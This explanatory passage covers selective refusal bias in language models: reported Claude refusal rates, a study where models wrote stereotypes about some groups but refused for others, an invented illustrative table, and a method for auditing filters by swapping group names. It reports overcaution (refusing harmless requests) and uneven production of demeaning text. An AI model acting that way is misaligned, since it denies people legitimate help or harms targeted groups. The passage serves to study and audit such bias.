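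In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations that included bias, and had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests on Anthropic's website.

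### Is it unfair to refuse more often about some groups?

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models refuse toxic requests about some groups but answer the same requests about others. In one example, a model declines to write stereotypes about Mexican people but writes them about French people. Kumar and colleagues found that models refused negative descriptions more often than positive ones.

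Refusing to write abuse about a group protects it, but refusing a harmless question because of its subject denies people help. An audit should therefore measure the two kinds of refusal separately, much as the equalized odds gap separates deserving from undeserving applicants. The figures below are invented.

| | Toxic requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| About group 1 | 95% | 20% |
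| About group 2 | 70% | 5% |

This model protects group 1 from abuse better than group 2, but it also refuses more harmless requests about group 1. Comparing overall refusal rates would show only that it refuses requests about group 1 more often. The model should refuse more of the toxic requests about group 2 and fewer of the harmless ones about group 1. Just equalising the overall refusal rates would not be a good remedy.

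One could defend treating abuse more strictly when it targets groups that face more violence, because the same sentence may do them more harm. That argument supports extra care in borderline cases, such as ambiguous jokes, but it does not justify writing plainly demeaning text about anyone else or refusing harmless questions. It also does not justify differences in treatment that arose only because the training examples mentioned some groups more often.

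Filters could widen these gaps, since commercial moderation services already flag many harmless texts about Jewish people. The false alarm rates for CASCADE, SelfGrader and DoubtProbe are averages over all the prompts in a set, so they don't show which groups the wrongly blocked prompts were about. A developer could find out by swapping the group names in toxic and harmless prompts, then running both sets with and without the filter.
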